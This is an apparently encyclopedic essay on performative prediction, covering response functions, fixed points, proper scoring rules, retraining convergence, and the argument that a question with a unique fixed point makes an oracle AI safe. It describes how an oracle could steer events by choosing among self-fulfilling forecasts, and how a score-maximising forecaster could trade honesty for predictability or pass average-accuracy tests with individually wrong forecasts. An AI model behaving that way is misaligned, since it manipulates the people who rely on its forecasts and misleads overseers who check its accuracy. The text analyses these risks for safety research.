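# Fixed points in performative prediction and whether a unique one makes forecasting safe

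## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and the argument from a single fixed point

A forecast is performative when announcing it changes the probability of the event it describes. Forecasts of elections, prices, epidemics and bank failures are often performative, because the people who read them also affect what happens. Economists and philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about whether anyone can issue a correct forecast under such conditions. The question has returned with proposals for "oracle" AI, systems that only answer questions about the world. If an oracle's answers change events, it can influence the world by answering. One argument that such a system could still be safe is that some questions have only one forecast that stays correct once it is public, and a forecaster confined to that forecast would seem to have no means of manipulation.

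A bank run gives the simplest case. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the figure and decide whether to withdraw their money. Write p for the published probability and f(p) for the probability that the run then has. The map f is the response function, and in their example it is

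f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes 0.3, the probability of a run becomes about 0.25. If it publishes 0.8, the probability becomes about 0.82. Both forecasts are wrong once published. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 remain correct after publication, because the product is zero at those values and so f(p) = p. Such a forecast is a fixed point of f. Machine learning researchers call it performatively stable, because it is the best forecast for the data that results from publishing it.

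The slope of the response is how much the true probability changes per unit change in the forecast. In this example, the slope near 0.1 is 0.4, so raising the published forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by about 0.4 points. Near 0.6 the slope is about 1.2, and depositors overreact. If the newspaper publishes 0.5 instead of 0.6, the true probability becomes 0.476, which is lower than the published forecast. The Lipschitz constant of f is the upper bound on the size of the slope, and when it is below 1, f has exactly one fixed point.

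Judging a forecast's effect also requires the baseline, which is the probability of the event if no forecast is announced. The function f(p) doesn't give the baseline, because it only covers cases where some forecast p is announced. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) treats it separately, as the reaction to an oracle that declines to answer. If the bank's baseline is 0.05, announcing even the lowest of the three fixed points doubles the risk of a run.

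The bank example is self-fulfilling because a higher forecast makes the run more likely over nearly the whole range. In the self-defeating case the slope is negative, so a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Suppose a city publishes the probability that a road will jam on a holiday morning, the baseline is 0.8, and drivers respond according to f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the city announces 0.8, many drivers stay at home and the probability falls to 0.32. If it announces 0.32, more of them drive and the probability rises to 0.61. The announced probability equals the resulting one only at 0.5. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, uses traffic jams and bank runs as model cases of the two patterns, and attributes the difference to two sorts of people: "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same.

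A fixed point need not be a self-fulfilling prophecy. The forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point because it is still correct after it is announced, but the announcement does not cause the sunrise. The traffic forecast of 0.5 is also a fixed point, even though every driver who reacts to it reacts against it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy that are not part of the definition of a fixed point. A different belief would have to have produced a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must mistake the order of causes, thinking that the belief merely reflected the facts.

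### The debate over public prediction

Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are in general impossible, because a public prediction can negate itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the modern discussion to that thesis. Twenty years after Morgenstern, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite problem, a prediction that makes itself true, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, the Last National Bank is solvent but fails in 1932 after a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton thought this pattern was peculiar to human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He mentioned the reverse case, in which a prediction prevents its own fulfilment, in a footnote and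 called it the "suicidal prophecy".

In Merton's parable, the person who predicted the bank's collapse will cite the collapse as proof of having been right, even though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. A good record of predictions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has described the world without influencing it. Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". He thought for a time that this effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but gave up that view after finding similar effects in biology.

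The doubts rested on a regress. A forecaster can correct a forecast for the audience's expected reaction, but the audience will react to the corrected forecast too, which calls for another correction, and so on. Two papers proposed a solution in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon studied election polls, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. In Palacio-Vera's summary of the first paper, P is the public prediction, p is the resulting price, and p = R(P) describes the market's reaction. The forecaster needs a value P* with R(P*) = P*. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology about continuous maps of a region into itself, to show that such a value exists if R is continuous and bounded.

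For a single probability, the argument can be shown on a graph with the announced forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The response curve plots the probability that results from each forecast. A forecast is correct exactly where this curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two values are equal. Since the resulting probability can't be below 0 or above 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0 and ends on or below it at a forecast of 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

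A correct forecast can exist even if the forecaster's successive corrections never reach it. Under the response f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who announces 0.2 sees 0.8, corrects to 0.8, sees 0.2, and can go on like that forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. The regress shows only that this method of finding a correct forecast can fail, so the impossibility claim does not follow from it.

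Karl Egil Aubert, a Norwegian mathematician, attacked Simon's version in 1982. He objected that the proof needs continuous variables and so does not apply to voters, who come in whole numbers. He also argued that pure mathematics could not establish what is possible in the social world, and that the proof was redundant because everyone has seen a published election forecast come true. According to BookOfProofs' *Person*, an online biography, Aubert also complained that Simon had used Brouwer's theorem where the intermediate value theorem, the elementary theorem behind the picture of the square, would do. Simon replied, the two exchanged a series of papers, and Simon was still writing on the problem in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). Barrow, who wrote a book on the limits of science, repeated in a letter, *In short* (1998), that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be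 applied to discrete systems like choices".

Aubert and Barrow are right on the narrow point, but it weakens Simon's conclusion only slightly. Suppose forecasts come only in whole percentage points, and the response moves by at most one point for each point of the forecast. Then there are two neighbouring forecasts where the response is at or above the lower one and at or below the higher one, and at least one of them is within a point of the truth, even if no forecast is exactly correct. The objection is weaker still when the forecast is itself a probability, because the chance of a run can vary smoothly with the published forecast even though each depositor either withdraws or does not. The objection is stronger when the response jumps. If a regulator guarantees all deposits once the published risk reaches 0.5, the response can drop from 0.7 to 0.05 at that point, leaving no forecast that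 would be correct once published.

Aubert's second complaint deserves more weight. The theorem covers every continuous response function, but it can't establish that a given audience has one. A second critique, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, goes further and argues that Simon's proof depends mainly on assumptions about society, and little on the mathematics. In economics, according to Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera adds that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know R in full, including how far the public will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast could exist without anyone ever finding it.

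Perdomo has since removed much of that last difficulty by showing that a forecaster can learn from observed reactions, with modest computation, to issue forecasts that match outcomes on average. In the same paper, Perdomo also finds that such forecasts are often undesirable. The 1954 work aimed to show that a correct public forecast exists. How many such forecasts exist and whether they are desirable are separate questions, which are most important when the forecaster has a stake in the answers.

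### Scoring rules and what they reward

People who pay for forecasts, or train systems to make them, can reward accuracy with a scoring rule, which assigns the forecaster a number based on the forecast and the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when the event's true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if it is larger whenever p differs from q. Under a strictly proper rule, the only way for forecasters to maximise their expected score is to report exactly what they believe. The logarithmic rule, which gives the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. With the sign reversed, it is the loss that developers use to train large language models.

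The definition has a condition built into it. The true probability q stands still while the forecaster considers different reports. The quadratic rule, another strictly proper one, shows well what happens when it does not. For a yes-or-no event the forecaster earns 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event occurs and 1 − 2p² if it does not. Averaging over the two outcomes with weights q and 1 − q, and rearranging, gives

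expected score = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)² − 2(p − q)².

The last term is a penalty for error, equal to twice the squared gap between the report and the true probability. The middle term is a reward for predictable events and does not contain the report. It is zero for a coin toss and rises to 1/2 for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to. A perfectly accurate forecaster therefore earns 0.5 on a coin toss and 1 on a certainty.

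If the forecaster can't influence q, it still earns more on predictable events, but whether it is asked about such events is luck. It can raise its expected score only by moving its report p closer to q. For an event with a fixed probability of 0.7, an honest report earns 0.58 on average, while reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both earn 0.50.

With a performative forecast, q becomes f(p), so the report p now affects both terms. At each of the bank's three fixed points the penalty is zero, so the score depends only on how predictable the event is. It is 0.82 at a forecast of 0.1, 0.52 at 0.6, and 0.82 at 0.9. A forecaster choosing among these honest answers by score would avoid the middle one and be indifferent between the one where the bank probably survives and the one where it probably fails. The logarithmic rule favors predictable events as the quadratic rule does. Under it, an accurate forecaster's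 expected score is the negative of the event's entropy (a measure of its uncertainty), so the score is highest when the outcome is certain.

### The argument from uniqueness

When a forecast has several fixed points, the forecaster must choose between them, and the question gives no grounds for the choice. Heitzig gives the example of a startup founder who asks an oracle how likely the company is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, the probability of success becomes 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the probability becomes 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 would also make itself true, but that fixed point is unstable. The oracle's choice therefore affects the founder's future, and a capable system could learn to choose figures that lead to outcomes it favours. Heitzig concludes that designers should remove the oracle's choice between fixed points but not its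 influence, since people consult an oracle so that its answer can influence them.

If the problem is that the forecaster can choose among several fixed points, a question with only one seems harmless. The uniqueness argument has the following steps.

1. The forecaster reports a fixed point of the response function.
2. The question has exactly one fixed point.
3. So the forecaster has nothing to choose.
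4. So the forecaster cannot manipulate anyone.
5. So the forecast is safe.

The paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues contains both a careful version of this idea and the main reason to doubt it. In discussing why fixed points are worth having despite their limitations, they suggest that people might consult a model that reliably reports fixed points "only in situations in which a unique desirable fixed point exists". By including "desirable", they concede that uniqueness alone does not take the argument from the fourth step to the fifth, and they leave whoever decides which questions to ask to judge the outcome. In the paper's model, the expert knows the response function and the person asking does not, so the asker would have to establish from other sources that the function has only one fixed point and that this fixed point is a good one.

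The doubt concerns the first step. The same paper shows that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are response functions for which "performatively optimal reports are not fixed points, even if one exists and is unique". A performatively optimal report is the one that scores best when the forecast's own effect on the event counts too. The quadratic identity shows why it can differ from the fixed point. Close to the fixed point, a small error lowers the score very little, while the same small move may make the event noticeably more predictable. A forecaster who maximises the score will then give up some accuracy for predictability, and so will not give the only honest answer. The forecaster still has the choice that the third step rules out, because any number between 0 and 1 can be announced, not only a fixed point.

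Defenders of the argument can answer that this is a problem with the reward, and that some other way of training or paying forecasters may secure the first step. That is a fair answer, but it makes the first step a claim about how the forecaster came to make its reports, which no fact about the question can establish. The second step is a claim about the audience, and knowing that readers respond mildly enough to leave one fixed point gives no information about what the forecaster is trying to do.

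The move from the third step to the fourth is also weaker than it looks, because it considers one question in isolation, with its wording and audience already fixed. A forecaster who can influence the choice of question, its wording or its audience can have a single admissible answer to each question and still have a choice.

### What "safe" can mean

The last step of the argument uses the word "safe", which has at least three meanings, and a forecast can be safe in one sense but not in another.

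The report may be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues count a report p as honest if it equals, or nearly equals, f(p), the probability the forecaster believes the event will have once p is published. Their reason is practical, since a reader can then rely on the number. If the gap between p and f(p) could be any size, the true risk of a bank run might be far above or below the published one, and nobody could draw a useful conclusion from it. This standard does not depend on how the forecaster arrived at the report.

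The forecaster may refrain from steering, which means choosing a forecast because of the events it will bring about. The newspaper's system could report honestly and still steer, by publishing 0.9 rather than 0.1 because it favours a run. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an incentive to bring about more predictable fixed points undesirable even when the predictions are roughly accurate. They write that, ideally, a very capable oracle would not think about how to influence the world at all. A forecaster can also avoid steering and still be inaccurate. If the city announces its baseline figure of 0.8 for the traffic jam because that is the probability without an announcement, it is not steering, but the published figure is wrong by a wide margin.

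A false forecast can be harmless. In the traffic example, announcing that a jam is certain lowers its true probability to 0.2, the lowest any forecast can achieve, and the drivers who still set out benefit. An honest forecast can also do damage, even if the forecaster has no preference about the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 0.05 probability of failing if the newspaper doesn't mention it, but any mention frightens depositors, so that a published forecast of p makes the probability f(p) = 0.72 + 0.2p. The only fixed point is 0.9. A system that always reports fixed points will publish 0.9, and the forecast will be accurate, but the bank will very probably fail, whereas it would very probably have survived if the system had published nothing.

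## Performatively stable points: when they exist, when there is only one, and whether retraining finds it

The uniqueness argument assumes that the forecaster reports a fixed point and that the question has exactly one. Machine learning researchers have examined both assumptions since 2020, in a more general setting where an institution publishes a predictive model instead of a single number. For example, a bank trains a model on past loans to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and charges more interest when the estimate is high. Higher interest makes default more likely, so next year's data depend on this year's model. The bank will usually retrain the model on the new data, but the retrained model changes the data again.

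### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this loop the mathematical form that most later work uses. A model has parameters θ, such as the weights that a credit model gives to income and existing debts. The distribution map D takes the parameters to the data that result from using the model, so D(θ) describes the applicants and defaults that the bank sees after adopting the model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a single data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

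PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself bring about. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data from D(θ), the distribution that arises when θ is in use. Retraining a stable model on those data therefore returns the same model.

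Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each toss carries a label, +1 or −1. For tosses labelled +1, the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θ, and the true probability is 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and εθ is the bias the forecast adds. Tosses labelled −1 are the mirror image. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 0.75 for tosses labelled +1, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77. It overstates the bias because a stronger forecast makes the coin more predictable, and its average loss is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188.

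A forecast of one event is the simplest case of such a model, with the published probability p in place of θ. The data are a single yes-or-no outcome, which is "yes" with probability f(p), and the loss is a strictly proper score with its sign reversed. The forecast p is stable if no other report has a lower expected loss when the event's probability is held at f(p). Strict propriety makes f(p) the only best report at that probability, so p is stable exactly when p = f(p), meaning it is a fixed point. Retraining replaces the forecast p with f(p), and the endless corrections that worried the economists of the 1950s were repeated retraining of this kind.

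Stability is a weaker property for a model that covers many cases. A stable linear model is the best linear model for the data that result from its use, but it can still be inaccurate for particular groups of applicants if the true relationship isn't linear.

An outsider can check stability much more easily than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. To test whether a published forecast of 0.1 is stable, an outsider only has to count how often the event happens when the forecast is 0.1. Testing whether it is optimal requires comparing it with all the forecasts that nobody published. Uniqueness is hard to check for the same reason, because observing that 0.1 is a fixed point gives no information about whether 0.9 is another.

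Both definitions also assume that the world always reacts to a given model in the same way, whichever models came before it. But depositors who have lived through a false alarm may well react differently to the next alarm.

### When a stable point exists

For a single probability, a stable forecast exists whenever f is continuous, by the argument from Brouwer's theorem that Grunberg and Modigliani introduced. With many parameters, several models may fit the data equally well. Retraining then maps one model to a set of models, and Brouwer's theorem only covers maps with a single value. Perdomo and colleagues instead use Kakutani's theorem, a 1941 extension of Brouwer's to maps whose values are sets. It applies if each set is convex, meaning that any blend of two best models is also a best model, and if the sets do not change too abruptly as the starting model varies. A convex loss guarantees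 the first condition.

The data must also vary continuously with the model. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no event, the distance between the outcomes under forecasts p and r is the gap between f(p) and f(r), so the smallest possible ε is the Lipschitz constant of f. Their existence theorem holds for any finite ε, so a stable point exists even if the audience reacts strongly, as long as the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded region. Boundedness matters because if the outcome always equals the forecast plus one, and the forecaster can announce any number, no forecast is right.

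If the response jumps, there may be no stable point. In the simplest counterexample from the same paper, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is 1/2 or more, and 1 if the forecast is below 1/2. Every forecast is wrong, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A forecast of 1/2 is still optimal, because its squared loss is 1/4 and every other forecast has a larger squared loss.

Jumps of this kind are common. Physicians treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice" for this reason. For a single probability, though, a jump can remove the last fixed point only if it takes the response from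 above the diagonal to below it. An effective treatment that starts at a threshold can cause such a jump, but a panic that starts at a threshold can't, because it makes the response jump upwards.

### When there is only one

If the response f is weak enough that its Lipschitz constant is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that f has exactly one fixed point and that applying f repeatedly converges to it from any starting forecast. There can't be two fixed points because, for any two different forecasts p and r, the distance between f(p) and f(r) is smaller than the distance between p and r. If p and r were both fixed points, these distances would be equal. Oesterheld and colleagues describe such a response as a world that "dampens" the influence of the prediction.

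The traffic forecast f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p meets the condition, since the size of its slope is 0.6. If the city keeps correcting its forecast after 0.32 and 0.61, it will announce 0.44, then 0.54, and approach 0.5.

The bank-run function does not meet this condition, because its slope is above 1 for every forecast between 0.3 and about 0.77. At the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the slope is 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 respectively. If the newspaper starts at 0.5 and keeps replacing its forecast with the observed frequency of runs, it publishes 0.476, then 0.446, then 0.410. After ten rounds the forecast is 0.116, and it continues to fall towards 0.1. If the newspaper starts at 0.61, the forecast rises to 0.9.

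All three fixed points are performatively stable, but 0.6 is not stable in the everyday sense. Near 0.6, any error grows by about 22% in each round, so retraining reaches 0.6 only if it starts there. Near 0.1 and 0.9, errors shrink. The newspaper's first forecast therefore determines which fixed point retraining reaches, and so whether the bank probably survives or probably fails, even if neither the newspaper nor its system favors either outcome.

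When the forecast is a single probability, a weaker condition than Banach's is enough for uniqueness. If f is continuous and its slope stays below 1, however negative it gets, there is exactly one fixed point, because f(p) − p falls as p rises and so can be zero only once. A purely self-defeating forecast with a continuous response therefore always has exactly one fixed point, however strongly the audience reacts. But the weaker condition does not guarantee that retraining will reach the fixed point.

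### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues call the retraining procedure repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the institution collects data from D(θ) under its current model and adopts the model with the lowest average loss on those data. Their main theorem gives a condition under which this converges to a unique stable model. Besides the sensitivity ε, it involves two properties of the loss. The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards in the parameters at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ. It is β-smooth if changing the parameters or a data point by a distance d changes the loss's gradient by at most βd. Retraining converges if

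ε < γ/β.

If two models are a distance d apart, the data they bring about differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the average loss differ by at most βεd. When the loss is γ-strongly convex, a change in the gradient moves the minimum by at most that change divided by γ. After one round of retraining, the two models are therefore at most ρd apart, where ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, every round brings the models closer together, and Banach's theorem implies that there is exactly one stable point and that retraining converges to it from any starting model.

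For a single probability under squared loss, β equals γ, so the condition is that the Lipschitz constant of f is below 1. The speed of convergence depends heavily on how far below 1 it is. Seven rounds reduce the initial error to under a hundredth of its size when ρ = 0.5, but it can take 459 rounds when ρ = 0.99. Perdomo and colleagues assume at first that the institution sees the whole distribution. When it retrains on finite samples, they guarantee only that the model gets close to the stable point, and they require ρ to be below 1/2.

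They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. For example, suppose the loss is convex but not strongly convex. Let the forecast θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = εθ, and let the loss be βyθ, with β positive. The only stable point is 0. If the forecaster starts at 0.1, the outcome is slightly positive, and retraining moves the forecast to −1 to minimize the loss. The outcome is then negative, so retraining moves the forecast to 1, and it keeps jumping between −1 and 1 forever. This happens for every positive ε, so retraining can fail to reach a unique stable point even when the audience barely reacts to the forecast. A loss that is strongly convex but not smooth allows a similar cycle.

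The limit on sensitivity is just as strict. With squared loss, an outcome of 1 + εθ and no bounds on θ, no stable point exists if ε is 1. If ε is 1.5, the only stable point is −2, and retraining from anywhere else moves away from it, with the error growing by half in each round. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the theorem's convergence rate is also the best possible, because for some problems that meet all the assumptions, the error after each round of retraining is at least about ρ times what it was before.

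Perdomo and colleagues tried the procedure in a simulated credit market. They took 18,357 loan applicants from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression to ten features. The simulated applicants could alter three of these: their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. Each applicant shifted these three features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk, but their record of default stayed the same. A larger ε made manipulation easier.

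Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. In a version with two features, the model settled close to the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large. The theoretical conditions were stricter than the simulation required. With these settings, γ/β was at most about 0.03, and only the smallest ε the researchers tried, 0.01, fell below it. They also tested repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step towards a better model in each round instead of retraining fully. It converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the condition in its theorem. The applicants' data were real, but the researchers chose the rule for how applicants reacted. The experiment therefore checks the mathematics but gives little evidence of how strongly real borrowers respond.

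### A unique fixed point that retraining misses

Suppose a forecast is so strongly self-defeating that

f(p) = 1.5 − 2p,

with values above 1 replaced by 1 and values below 0 replaced by 0. The only fixed point is 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.51, one percentage point away, sees a true probability of 0.48 and announces that next. The following announcements are 0.54, 0.42, 0.66, 0.18 and 1. After a forecast of 1 the event never happens, so the forecaster announces 0. After a forecast of 0 the event always happens, so the forecaster announces 1 again, and the cycle never ends. Every forecast in it has the largest error a probability can have, although a perfectly accurate forecast was available throughout.

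So even if a question has only one fixed point, a forecaster trained on its own past results may not report it, and the uniqueness argument requires that it does. The earlier example f(p) = 1 − p is the borderline case, where errors neither grow nor shrink. With a slope of −2, they double each round until the forecast reaches the ends of the range.

Smaller updates solve the problem here. If the forecaster moves only a quarter of the way from the last forecast to the observed frequency, 0.51 is followed by 0.5025 and then 0.5006, and the error falls by three quarters each time. Under squared loss, this is repeated gradient descent with a small step. At the bank's middle fixed point, 0.6, smaller steps only slow the drift away, because the observed frequency there always lies further from 0.6 than the forecast did.

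Updating cautiously matters even more with several forecasters. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners who all predict and influence the same outcome. Under suitable conditions, the group settles on forecasts that are both stable and optimal, wherever it starts. If the learners update too fast, the system becomes unstable and can become formally chaotic, meaning that the forecasts neither settle down nor fall into a regular cycle. A single forecaster could learn from its own errors to slow down, but in a group each learner's errors depend partly on how fast the others update.

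### Finding stable points when the response is strong

Several papers since 2024 have tried to get past the limit at ρ = 1. Khorsandi and colleagues retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the response is f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p near its fixed point of 0.5, plain retraining multiplies the error by 1.5 each round and reverses its sign. If the forecaster instead announces the average of the last two observed frequencies, overshoots in opposite directions partly cancel, and the error shrinks by about 13% per round in the long run. For the problems they study, where the data depend on a model's predictions and not directly on its parameters, averaging two rounds guarantees convergence for ρ below about 1.155, rather than only below 1.

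They also prove a limit on how much reusing old data can help. In the original framework, any method that retrains on weighted combinations of past data will, on some problem, reduce the error by at most a factor of about ρ/2 per round. In their credit-scoring simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that followed each new model, and adding more rounds helped progressively less.

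The condition is also easier to meet if only part of the change in the data is a reaction to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), a share α of the shift has outside causes, and retraining multiplies the error by (1 − α)ρ instead of ρ. If half the shift has outside causes, the condition allows twice the sensitivity. But outside changes also move the stable point, so it may have moved by the time the institution retrains.

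Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when ρ is above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete in general, so the difficulty is no longer specific to retraining. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general method is known, and it includes finding Nash equilibria in games. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. It applies from just above 1, with the exact point depending on the accuracy required. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that retrains on observed data needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Adding a penalty that makes the loss more strongly convex could bring ρ below 1 and remove the difficulty, but they warn that this can also eliminate the meaningful stable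 points.

These hardness results concern models with many parameters. For a single probability with a continuous response, a simple search finds a fixed point whatever the slope of the response. If the event happens more often than the announced forecast, there is a fixed point above that forecast, and if it happens less often, there is one below. Each announcement therefore halves the range to search, and seven narrow it to less than one percentage point. The forecaster needs enough similar cases to estimate the frequency at each announcement, and the way the audience responds to forecasts must stay the same during the search. If there are several fixed points, the search finds only one and doesn't show whether others exist.

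### Accuracy through randomisation

Perdomo avoids both the limit on ρ and the assumption of continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. The forecaster first makes a sequence of forecasts and observes the outcomes. To choose each forecast, the forecaster weights every past error by how closely the past case and forecast resemble the present case and a candidate forecast. The forecaster then announces a candidate for which the weighted errors cancel, or 0 or 1 if the errors all push in one direction. A binary search finds this number, and the forecaster needs no model of the audience. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of the n past forecasting rules at random for each new case.

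Perdomo proves that the average error of the resulting forecasts, measured by any test in a chosen collection, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Each test checks for errors that vary with the forecast or with the features of the case. For yes-or-no events under squared loss, and with suitable tests, the randomised forecaster is also approximately performatively stable, meaning that no forecasting rule in a chosen comparison class would have done noticeably better on the same data.

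*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to other models. Any learning method with no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed model in hindsight, produces a stable mixture if the institution chooses at random among the models it has deployed. However, the number of models it must deploy grows as a power of 1/δ for an accuracy of δ. Farina and Perdomo reduce this number to roughly d log(1/δ) for a model with d parameters and a convex loss, and prove that for high accuracy no method can do much better in general. They also show that if ρ is at most 1 and the loss is strongly convex and smooth, the institution can average the parameters of the models in their mixture to get a single stable model. This includes the case ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail.

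However, a forecaster that randomises can be right on average even though each forecast is wrong. In the earlier example, the regulator guarantees all deposits once the published risk of a run reaches 0.5, which cuts the true risk from 0.7 to 0.05. A randomising forecaster can announce a figure just under 0.5 in about 69% of cases and exactly 0.5 in the rest. Runs then happen in half of all cases, as forecast, but the true risk is 0.7 whenever the figure is just under 0.5 and 0.05 whenever it is 0.5. Perdomo's tests vary continuously with the forecast, so they barely distinguish 0.499 from 0.5 and do not detect these errors. A reader who knew how depositors respond to each figure would detect them immediately. By the standard of honesty that Oesterheld and colleagues use, neither forecast is honest.

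### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Even a stable point that is unique and easy to reach may not be the best-scoring one. Perdomo and colleagues give an upper bound on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. If changing a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then every stable model lies within a distance of

2Lε/γ

of every optimal one. The proof compares the two models in two steps. Let d be the distance between them. On the stable model's data, switching to the optimal model raises the average loss by at least γd²/2, because the loss is strongly convex. Replacing those data with the optimal model's own data can then lower its loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimal model has no higher risk than the stable one, the reduction must at least cover the increase, so γd²/2 is at most Lεd. Dividing by d gives the bound.

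For a single probability under squared loss, the bound on the distance between the stable and optimal forecasts is the Lipschitz constant of f. If each one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most 0.05 points, the two forecasts are within five percentage points of each other. For the traffic forecast, the constant is 0.6 and the fixed point is 0.5, so every forecast from 0 to 1 is within the bound.

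Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show how little the bound can guarantee. In their example the outcome is z = εθ and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Retraining takes the outcome as given and chooses θ = (β/γ)z, so the only stable point is 0, except in the special case ε = γ/β. Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

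If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and the risk is highest at 0, so the unique stable model is the worst model available. If ε is also below γ/β, the convergence theorem applies, and retraining leads to this model from every starting point.

For instance, with β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −10 and 10, the risk is −0.25θ². An institution that starts at θ = 10 has the lowest possible risk, −25. The first round of retraining moves θ to 7.5, with a risk of about −14, and the second moves it to 5.6, with a risk of about −8. The risk keeps rising towards 0 as the model approaches the stable point. Each round improves the model on the current data, but the resulting change in the data more than cancels the improvement. Widening the range of θ can make the final gap arbitrarily large. The distance bound is 15 here, which is useless because no allowed model is more than 10 away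 from the stable one.

Under squared loss, the gap is bounded for a single probability, because an accurate forecast never has an expected loss above 1/4. But the unique fixed point can still be the forecast with the highest expected loss. Let f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. The slope is 0.9, so the only fixed point is 0.5 and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The expected loss of announcing p is 0.05 + 0.8p − 0.8p², which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Announcing 0 or 1 gives a loss of only 0.05. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore announce 0 or 1, although either forecast is off by 0.05 and 0.5 is the only accurate one.

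Miller and colleagues prove a general threshold of ε = γ/(2β). Below it, the performative risk is convex if the data also meet a condition on how they respond to blends of two models, so a search that always moves towards lower risk will find the optimum. When f is a straight line with a positive slope and the loss is squared error, the threshold is a slope of 1/2.

Perdomo's randomised forecasts can do just as badly. In one example, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and one point below it for higher forecasts. No forecast is a fixed point, but a forecaster who mixes equally between 0.5 and a slightly higher forecast passes the continuous tests almost perfectly. These forecasts are always close to 0.5 and give no information about which events will happen. Their squared loss is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast here, while always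 announcing 0 or always announcing 1 would give a loss of 0.01.

"Worse" in all these results means a higher loss for the forecaster, not more harm to the people the forecast affects, who appear in the calculation only as data. With f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, announcing 0 and announcing 1 are both optimal, each with a loss of 0.05. If the event is a bank run, the bank has a 95% chance of surviving when the forecaster announces 0 and a 95% chance of failing when the forecaster announces 1.

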